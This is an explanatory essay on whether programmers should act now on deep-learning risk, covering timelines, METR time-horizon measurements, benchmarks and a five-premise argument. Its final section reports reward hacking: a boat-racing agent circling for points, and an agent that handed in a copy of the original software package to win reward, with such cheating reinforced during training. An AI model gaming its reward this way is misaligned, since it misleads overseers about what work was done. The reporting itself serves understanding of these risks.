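# Whether programmers should act now on the risks of deep learning, given uncertain timelines to general intelligence

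## The question and the argument in steps

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them instead of writing out instructions. A programmer sets up a neural network, a long formula containing many adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time until the network makes few errors on a body of data or earns a high reward on a task. The method is called "deep" because the networks have many layers.

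The results of deep learning have led some researchers and programmers to argue that work on its dangers should begin now, before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Others think this work is premature. Some of them believe computers are far too weak for AGI, and others believe nobody understands the brain well enough to reproduce what it does.

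### One small network

Teachers often introduce the method with handwritten digits. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, contains a complete working program for recognizing them. A programmer trying to do this with rules might define a nine as a loop with a stroke below it on the right. Real handwriting produces exceptions almost at once, and every fix to the rule creates more. A cruder rule, which is easy to code, is to measure how dark the image is and choose the digit whose average darkness is nearest. It gets 22.25% of test images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

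The textbook's network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, followed by a middle layer of 30 artificial neurons and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and one more adjustable number (its bias), and converts the sum z into a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The output neuron with the highest value gives the answer. The network has 23,860 weights and biases in total, and they start out random.

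Training needs a measure of error, which the textbook calls the cost:

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²

Here n is the number of training images, a is the list of ten outputs the network gives for an image, and y is the list it should have given, with a 1 for the right digit and 0 elsewhere. For each weight w, the program uses calculus to estimate the slope ∂C/∂w from ten images at a time, then takes a small step downhill by replacing w with w − η ∂C/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It goes through all 50,000 labelled images thirty times, making 150,000 rounds of adjustment. The network read 9,129 of 10,000 new images correctly after one pass, and 9,542 at its best. None of the program's 74 lines of code describes the shape of a digit.

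The example could give too favorable a picture of the method. The figures come from the best of three runs, and the same network never did better than guessing when its step sizes were badly chosen. An older learning technique, the support vector machine, scored 94.35% with its default settings and above 98.5% after tuning. This network also has only one middle layer, and the textbook calls a network "deep" only if it has two or more. In a deep network, later layers can build on what earlier ones detect, such as edges, then an eye, then a face. By 2013, well-designed networks had outperformed every other technique on this test, classifying 9,979 of 10,000 images correctly.

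Even the small network differs from ordinary software in two ways that matter for its dangers. A programmer can find and change a hand-written rule that goes wrong, but nobody can tell from the network's 23,860 numbers how it distinguishes a four from a nine. The textbook raises the possibility that a future artificial intelligence would be just as opaque to its makers. The programmer also wants the network to read more digits correctly, but that count usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so training lowers a smoother cost function instead, which does no harm with digits.

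### General intelligence, timelines and practitioners

A forecast of general intelligence is of little use without a definition of the term, because forecasters define it in different ways and some forecast something stronger. In a survey cited in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) asked AI researchers about human-level AI and separately about superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions.

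A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when human-level AI arrives. The researchers in that survey gave, on average, a 50% chance of it arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. These figures are two points on a curve, not a prediction that it will arrive in 2040. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used to say that human-level AI would come in between five and five hundred years. That is also a timeline, but nobody could plan with it without knowing how the probability is spread across those years.

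A practitioner is anyone who writes software for a living. This includes engineers at AI laboratories and the much larger number of programmers who build websites, payment systems or games and will never train a model.

### How the question reached programmers

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the leading image-recognition competition with a deep network called AlexNet. It sorted photographs into a thousand categories and had 60 million adjustable numbers, about 2,500 times as many as the digit reader. According to an account in the newsletter The Real AI, the result led one prospective student to expect human-like AI in something like a couple of decades, rather than a century or more. The student joined a deep-learning group in Montreal in 2013 and found that most colleagues had not considered whether the technology might end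 badly. Yoshua Bengio, a supervisor there who later became a prominent advocate of work on the risk, attributed the public's fears to too much science fiction. This is one person's recollection, written a decade later by someone with a side in the argument, but it suggests that experts were silent early on more because they had not thought about the danger than because they had judged it remote.

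In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published a two-part blog post on the subject. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He conceded in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that it was probably still decades off. He nevertheless wanted intensive technical research on safeguards to start at once. Press coverage focused mainly on his support for regulation, as in Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

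The careers charity 80,000 Hours framed the matter as a question of timing in *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, published in January 2016. Its answer drew on a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, whose personal 70% confidence interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years ahead, or from 2026 to 2136. If the remaining 30% is split evenly, 15% falls before 2026. 80,000 Hours compared a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years to being told of a 10% chance that aliens will land in that time. It added that the founding of OpenAI a month earlier would probably speed up progress and also bring money into safety research, but admitted that nobody knew how those effects would balance.

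Two years later, Raemon (2018), in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, told readers that if they had been waiting for concrete things to happen before worrying, "that time has come". This claim is Raemon's own. Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative named in the title, mainly contributed the advice to study the field full-time. The concrete things included DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and new chips designed for neural networks. Raemon had previously estimated the time to general intelligence at 25–100 years, but now thought ten years plausible and thirty quite likely. Raemon acknowledged that much of this came from what respected friends seemed to think, and that those friends might all be copying one another.

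Events could also mislead in the other direction. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the risks of its text generator GPT-2. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls going on Google's behalf to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In hindsight, he thinks he was basically right about that model.

Unlike these earlier appeals, Andy Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) singled out programmers. Jones wrote that anyone able to write a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library should expect the large safety laboratories to want to interview them. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) widened the call to web developers, designers, product managers and others who build software products.

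### Five premises

Put together, these appeals make an argument with five premises.

1. The results of deep learning so far make it a live possibility that the method will lead to general intelligence.
2. Systems with general intelligence, or systems on the way to it, can do grave harm unless people do protective work beforehand.
3. There is a real chance that such systems will arrive before protective work would be finished if people started it later.
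4. Programmers can do something now that lowers the expected harm.
5. What it costs them is small beside the expected benefit.

If all five premises hold, programmers have good reason to act now. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already published a shorter version of the argument, which Slate Star Codex reprints. He says that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, then asks what we can do now to improve the odds. His question assumes that we should act now, which premises 3 to 5 are meant to establish.

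Premise 1 is weaker than Russell's opening line. It requires only a live possibility, so a person can accept it while betting the other way. Sarah Constantin argued, in essays that Raemon discusses, that even programs able to master arbitrary arcade games gave no sign of understanding concepts or deliberating about them, so a key piece of general intelligence was missing. Raemon thought this was the best argument against imminent arrival but was not reassured, because it seemed to put the start of the upheaval at most a couple of decades away. Much more capable systems have since appeared, and the objection would have to hold for them too.

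Premise 2 rests partly on the gap between what programmers measure and what they want. Altman wrote that, as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he learned that programs often reach their assigned objective in ways nobody predicted. He thought the danger was more likely to come from a machine that is indifferent to people and uses resources they need to pursue some other goal than from a malevolent one. The premise also covers systems short of general intelligence, and that part can be true whatever the timeline.

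Premise 3 depends on how long protective work takes from start to finish (its lead time, L years) and how long people put off starting it (w years). If general intelligence arrives less than L years from now, even an immediate start comes too late. If it arrives more than L + w years from now, even the late starters finish in time. Between those dates, people who start now finish in time and people who delay do not. With an invented lead time of 15 years and a delay of 10, this window runs from 15 to 25 years ahead, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that there is a real chance of arrival within it. Half-finished protection is usually worth something, so in practice delay also does some harm if general intelligence arrives before the window.

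The early evidence for premise 4 is thin and comes from people asking programmers to act. 80,000 Hours reported in 2016 that the field lacked talent more than money. Jones, who was recruiting at the time, wrote in 2021 that his employer, the AI company Anthropic, lacked engineers. Both may well have been right, but a shortage of engineers at a laboratory does not show that one more engineer there would make the world safer, and it has little bearing on programmers who work elsewhere.

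Whether premise 5 holds depends on the action. Raemon suggested three hours of careful thought to anyone who had not yet given the subject that much. Critch advised people with three years of comfortable savings to leave their jobs and study. The premise is easy to accept for three hours of thought, but for quitting a job it needs much stronger support from the other four premises. Anyone who thinks the probabilities in those premises are very low has to justify quitting almost entirely by the size of the harm.

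### Where the two objections bear

Altman suggested that anyone guessing when general intelligence will arrive should think about computing power and algorithms, and the two standard objections divide the same way. The first, the hardware gap, is that computers lack the power general intelligence needs, or that their power will soon stop growing. The second, the neuroscience gap, is that we can't build general intelligence until we understand how the brain works.

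Both objections affect premises 1 and 3. If deep learning cannot get enough computing power, or if no amount of training can replace knowledge of the brain, its results so far do not point towards general intelligence and premise 1 fails. If the computing power or the knowledge comes slowly, premise 1 can still hold, but premise 3 is weaker because people who start late would have time to finish. Neither objection applies to the harm that less general systems can do, or to what programmers can do about it.

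These are usually arguments for delay. Chips improve and neuroscience advances, so someone who says that general intelligence must wait for either has granted that it may come. Some people make the stronger claim that it never will. Altman complained in 2015 of people "almost proud" of their belief that silicon would never replicate the algorithms in their neurons. A person could also argue that computing power will permanently stop growing before it reaches the necessary level. Either claim, if established, would refute premise 1 for general intelligence, but neither follows from the fact that today's machines fall short or that the brain is still poorly understood. Altman wrote, "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," so ignorance of the brain does not show that general intelligence is far off.

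A late date for general intelligence would not settle whether to act now either. Slate Star Codex pointed out that a person can expect AI soon and think it safe, or expect it late and think preparation urgent. In 2015 the blog claimed that sceptics and believers disagreed about when to start preparing, but hardly at all about when human-level AI would come. Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known worriers, had publicly given later dates than the average surveyed researcher. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the most vocal sceptic, said that even a very unlikely and very distant risk called for thought and precautionary measures, though he believed there was quite a bit of time. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the probability was low.

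By the blog's own description, the two camps agreed only that a couple of bright people should work on preliminary aspects of the problem. A web developer can accept that without changing her own work. Extending the claim to programmers in general requires premises 4 and 5, and saying when they should act requires an estimate of the lead time. Someone who expects general intelligence in forty years and thinks protection takes five can leave the work for decades. If they think protection takes thirty-five years, they can wait only five, though the hardware objection is equally sound in both cases.

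## What deep learning's results show about general ability

Premise 1 requires only a real possibility that deep learning will lead to general intelligence, and people who accept the premise usually do so because of deep learning's results. These results include very different things, such as high scores on fixed tests like sets of mathematics problems, success at longer tasks than older programs could complete, and programs producing things at work that their users would otherwise have had to make themselves.

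A high score on a fixed test shows that a program can solve problems of that kind and difficulty under test conditions, but gives little idea of how far the ability extends. Growth in the length of tasks that programs can complete is evidence about the speed of progress, and people can extrapolate from it with some justification, at least to similar tasks. Useful output at work comes closest to the definition of general intelligence, because real jobs involve colleagues, missing information and aims that change halfway through. It is also the hardest to measure, because the outcome depends on which tasks people hand over and how well they check the results.

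### Why the early successes were weak evidence

When AlexNet won the image-recognition contest in 2012, the winning error rate fell to 15.31%, from 25.77% the year before. By 2015 it was 3.57%, below the 5.1% that researchers had reported for a person. Other deep networks learned to play Atari video games, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, concluded from successes like these that human-level AI was reasonably possible within 5 to 10 years. Shakirov thought human-level reasoning might take about as long as image recognition, which had gone from AlexNet to human level in under three years. Nothing like that had happened by 2019. Each of these networks did one job. AlphaGo could not label a photograph, and its success at Go did not show how hard the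 next problem would be. Language tests could mislead people too. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models scored above people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

One of Shakirov's guesses was more accurate. He expected that a network good enough at predicting the next word of a text would begin to write coherent stories and answer questions with common sense. He thought this might happen within the year, which was much too soon, but today's language models did develop in roughly this way. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it further to earn rewards on tasks. A single model can now write code, draft a contract and play an unfamiliar game, so the most obvious flaw in the 2016 argument no longer applies.

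### How METR measures time horizons

Because one model can attempt many kinds of task, researchers can compare models released years apart on a single scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a person needs to complete a task as that scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

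METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its figures, explains the procedure. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets the same instructions, along with software that lets it run commands and use tools, and makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic curve on the logarithm of task length, which comes to:

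p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" refer to how long a person would need, and the model is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project could finish in that time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do two hours of an experienced employee's job.

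Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's rounded estimates for three OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These figures have changed slightly. METR originally put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

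From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the ends of that interval give doubling times of 5.6 and 3.5 months. Horizons certainly grew fast over those three years, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether growth sped up in early 2026.

The estimate is so uncertain because METR was running out of tasks that models fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones it had. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

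METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, though the figures are in line with the earlier trend.

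In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human knowledge workers. One of his complaints is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This affects the individual figures more than the trend. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which is possible because long tasks are the hardest to time.

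Witkin's other complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic, is more serious. A program scores them, no other people or programs are involved, resources are seldom short, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR itself lists these differences from real work. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

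The tasks are also mostly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other abilities, including self-driving and operating a computer, though often with less robust data. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. General intelligence, defined as the ability to do nearly all intellectual work, would arrive only once the horizons furthest behind had grown long enough. A horizon a thousandth as long as the one for software is ten doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it would reach software's current level in a little over three years. This assumes it grows as fast as the horizon for software, which nobody has shown to be true for every kind of work.

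### The objection about reliability

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, praised the care METR had taken over its tasks. One of them, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But Marcus thought METR's graph rested on a flawed premise. He objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and to rating a model by problems that it gets right only half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from a programmer. He also rejected claims spreading on social media that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks lasting over an hour.

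A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If METR is right, a stricter standard would delay each milestone but not prevent it. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after reaching 50%.

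Where failures have serious consequences, even 80% is too low. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But extending GPT-5's curve gives a rough estimate. The two published points give a β of about 0.81, so p reaches 0.99 when t is about half a minute. That is about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a difference of eight doublings, or nearly three years at the same pace. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape at very short task lengths and that β does not change from model to model. Marcus is therefore right that the headline figures greatly overstate what people can rely on a model to do. The trend data are good evidence that reliability is improving, but applying them to work that has to be right nearly every time is still an extrapolation.

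A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it would reliably complete could delegate them, but usually the only way to find out is to check the work.

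### Tests that models have nearly exhausted

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of advanced mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers had meant both tests to be hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to general ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the test puts a program into a new game-like environment without instructions, and the program has to work out the rules and the aim. Human testers solve essentially all the environments. ARC-AGI-3 rules out the long practice that the Atari networks had on each game before they played it well. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions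 per level than the human solvers.

The 99.9% depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra achieved it with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, also has a standard harness that removes this reasoning after every move, and with it Astra scored 62.7%. The standard harness is meant for comparing models from different companies fairly, and the lower score is the right one for that purpose, especially since rival developers cannot use the other harness. But there is little reason to remove the reasoning when testing what the system can do, since a person playing the game would also remember what she had just tried. Remembering moves within a game is still far from learning a job over several months, but even 62.7% on unfamiliar games is difficult to explain if deep learning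 can only repeat what it has practised.

The foundation says the result does not prove Astra has general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Fixed tests also have a more general limitation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, points out that most contain questions of fairly similar difficulty, so scores stay low for a long time, shoot up as models reach that level, and flatten out near the top. A jump to 98% shows that models have passed a certain level of difficulty, but not how far past it they are or whether they have improved as much at anything else.

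Astra's other scores vary much more. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Astra was ahead overall, by 166 to 164, but behind on the software tests, by 164 to 167.

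Newer models have already replaced these. In November 2026 Zvi reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. After some weeks of use, Zvi thought GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5, an older model. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that a model can score higher on tests without becoming a better tool.

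### A proof with no answer key

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points at which a particular function equals zero, apart from some trivial cases, have a real part of exactly 1/2. A proof would settle important questions about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published his as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

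No person could read a proof of that length, so confidence in it depends on the checking. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, tests each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed and that its main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, the checkers also compared Alpöge's statement with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and found that they matched.

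Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof one day after the announcement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, and that the company has also produced a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different.

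Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had one, so the result is much stronger evidence of original reasoning than any score on a test whose answers somebody already knows. However, Alpöge had been working with Claude for months, although he said that it "far outpaced" him near the end and admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the result. Mathematics is also unusual among intellectual work, because a computer can check with certainty whether a finished proof is correct.

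### What happens at work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well their models do work assigned by their own staff. From these, Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because it adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. More than a year earlier, GPT-5 did better than either on METR's tasks, succeeding 80% of the time at tasks of 25 minutes.

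Naam also estimates current models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. A specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster, so an hour and a half on METR's scale might be nine minutes for an employee. Dividing the estimates by ten still leaves a gap of three or four times, which is about two doublings, or well under a year of progress at recent rates.

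Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close a gap of this size, and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the horizon grows more slowly on real work than on tests. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, the trend on tests is a poor guide to when models will be able to do most jobs, and METR's answer to Marcus may not hold outside METR's own tasks. However, four months is a short period, and employees choose which tasks to give the model. They may well give a better model harder work, in which case its success rate on tasks of a given length would rise slowly even if its ability rose quickly.

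An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an existing model extra training. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. So improvements in models can improve what people produce. But this was a pilot with a single task and no group working without AI, and a computer can measure running time exactly.

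Models working without people have had more trouble improving something that experts had already refined. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR started six models from a recent record and let each run spend up to $10,000. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people do about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

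Users' reports are often more dramatic but much less reliable. Zvi passes on Eli Tyre's report of building software in 70 hours of screen time that would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. Those figures are Claude Fable's estimate of work that Tyre did with a Claude subscription. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how useful the software is.

### From checkable tasks to judgment

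METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The way companies train their models may explain this weakness. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass tests. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to become clear, as with the choice of a new research direction. Much intellectual work is like this, including deciding which problem is worth solving, whether an argument is good, and what a client who keeps changing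 her mind wants.

There is some evidence that newer models are not improving at judgment. Zvi reports that, with a shortcut removed, scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests models' taste in AI safety research, have declined over time and sometimes fall below chance. But he adds that the models may simply disagree with the people who wrote the answers, and the same doubt applies to any test of judgment that uses human opinion as its standard. Some users have had better experiences. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that Gemini 4 Neon picked out the right things when analysing an experiment and sometimes suggested further work she had not thought of, though she still could not get models to write good prose.

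These results do not support the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard notes, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch of Astra that people might come to see it as the model with which AGI began, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 41.4% on a test of automating workflows meets the charter's definition.

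Witkin's claim that the growth in time horizons shows almost nothing is also too strong. Programs could manage four-minute software tasks in 2023, and their successors handle tasks many times longer. Models trained by the same general method can learn unfamiliar games and have helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had sought since 1859. Anyone who rejects premise 1 must be confident that this progress will stop short of judgment, however much companies train their models and whatever new training methods they find. Models' poor judgment today does not justify that confidence, because they were poor at long programming tasks only a few years ago. The search for better methods may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' progress in the past year, mostly because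 of AI.

The evidence does not justify confidence in the opposite direction either. METR's software measurements go back to models from 2019, but its tests of judgment are new, so nobody can yet draw a comparable trend for the abilities that models most clearly lack. One person might reasonably put the chance that deep learning will acquire them at one in five, and another at four in five. Both accept premise 1, but they will probably disagree about how soon protective work has to be finished.

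## Which dangers exist already and which need general intelligence

The harms that premise 2 covers range from fraudulent emails to human extinction, and they require very different levels of ability from AI systems. A fraudster can do a lot of damage with a model that writes convincing messages and is poor at everything else. A company can cause an accident by rewarding its program for the wrong thing, and the program only has to be able to find a shortcut and have access to something that matters. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. On a large scale, this would require far more ability, because the system would have to defeat determined people.

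Greater ability makes some models more dangerous but might make others less so. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. For example, a model that wrongly turns away good tenants might do less harm if it were more capable, but a model that breaks into a hospital's computers would do more.

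### Doing exactly what the instructions say

Programmers already know a mild form of the accident. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, described it in a talk to AI researchers published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. His small daughter used to imitate him at work by slamming the keyboard and shouting "dammit". He said he shouted because computers always do exactly what you tell them to do, and almost never what you wanted.

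Tallinn borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. If you program a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Making the car obey the speed limit does not help much, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the car speeds up at a constant rate a, cruises at the limit v, and brakes at the same rate a. A trip of length d then takes

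T = d/v + v/a

The speed limit fixes the speed v, but the trip time T keeps falling as the acceleration a rises, so the program will always choose the highest acceleration the car can reach. For one kilometre at 50 km/h, going from a comfortable 1.5 m/s² to the 8 m/s² of an emergency stop cuts the trip from about 81 seconds to 74. No passenger would accept that to save seven seconds, but the program's goal doesn't include passenger comfort. Russell's general point is that a program will often push whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme.

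Deep learning makes this harder to avoid, because the programmer specifies only a score and training finds the behaviour that raises it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and the course passes 30 of them, so finishing earns 300. Three targets that reappear are close enough together for the boat to circle them every five seconds, which earns 1,080 points in a three-minute run. If the programmer adds a bonus of 500 for finishing, the score for finishing rises only to 800, so circling still earns more. A bonus of 1,000 raises it to 1,300, which is enough for a three-minute run, but if someone extends the run to five minutes,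 circling earns 1,800.

Better repairs exist, such as giving points only for progress along the course, but the programmer has to know the boat is circling before choosing one. Anyone watching the boat would notice quickly. Cheating is much harder to notice when the score depends on finished work. OpenAI describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) that was asked to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that complex cheating of this sort had grown more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced it.

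Tallinn warned against relying here on the programmer's intuition that people can always stop a program and debug it. Someone has to notice the fault first. When the program is a network as opaque as the digit reader, its makers usually have to change the training and hope that the new behaviour is better.

### What cheap labour makes possible

Carlini thinks programs can do great harm without being very intelligent. He wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, partly to persuade his younger self. His younger self had been right that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, but only because it was too incompetent to hurt anyone. Carlini argues that many harmful projects have stayed small because they need people, who are expensive and sometimes refuse.

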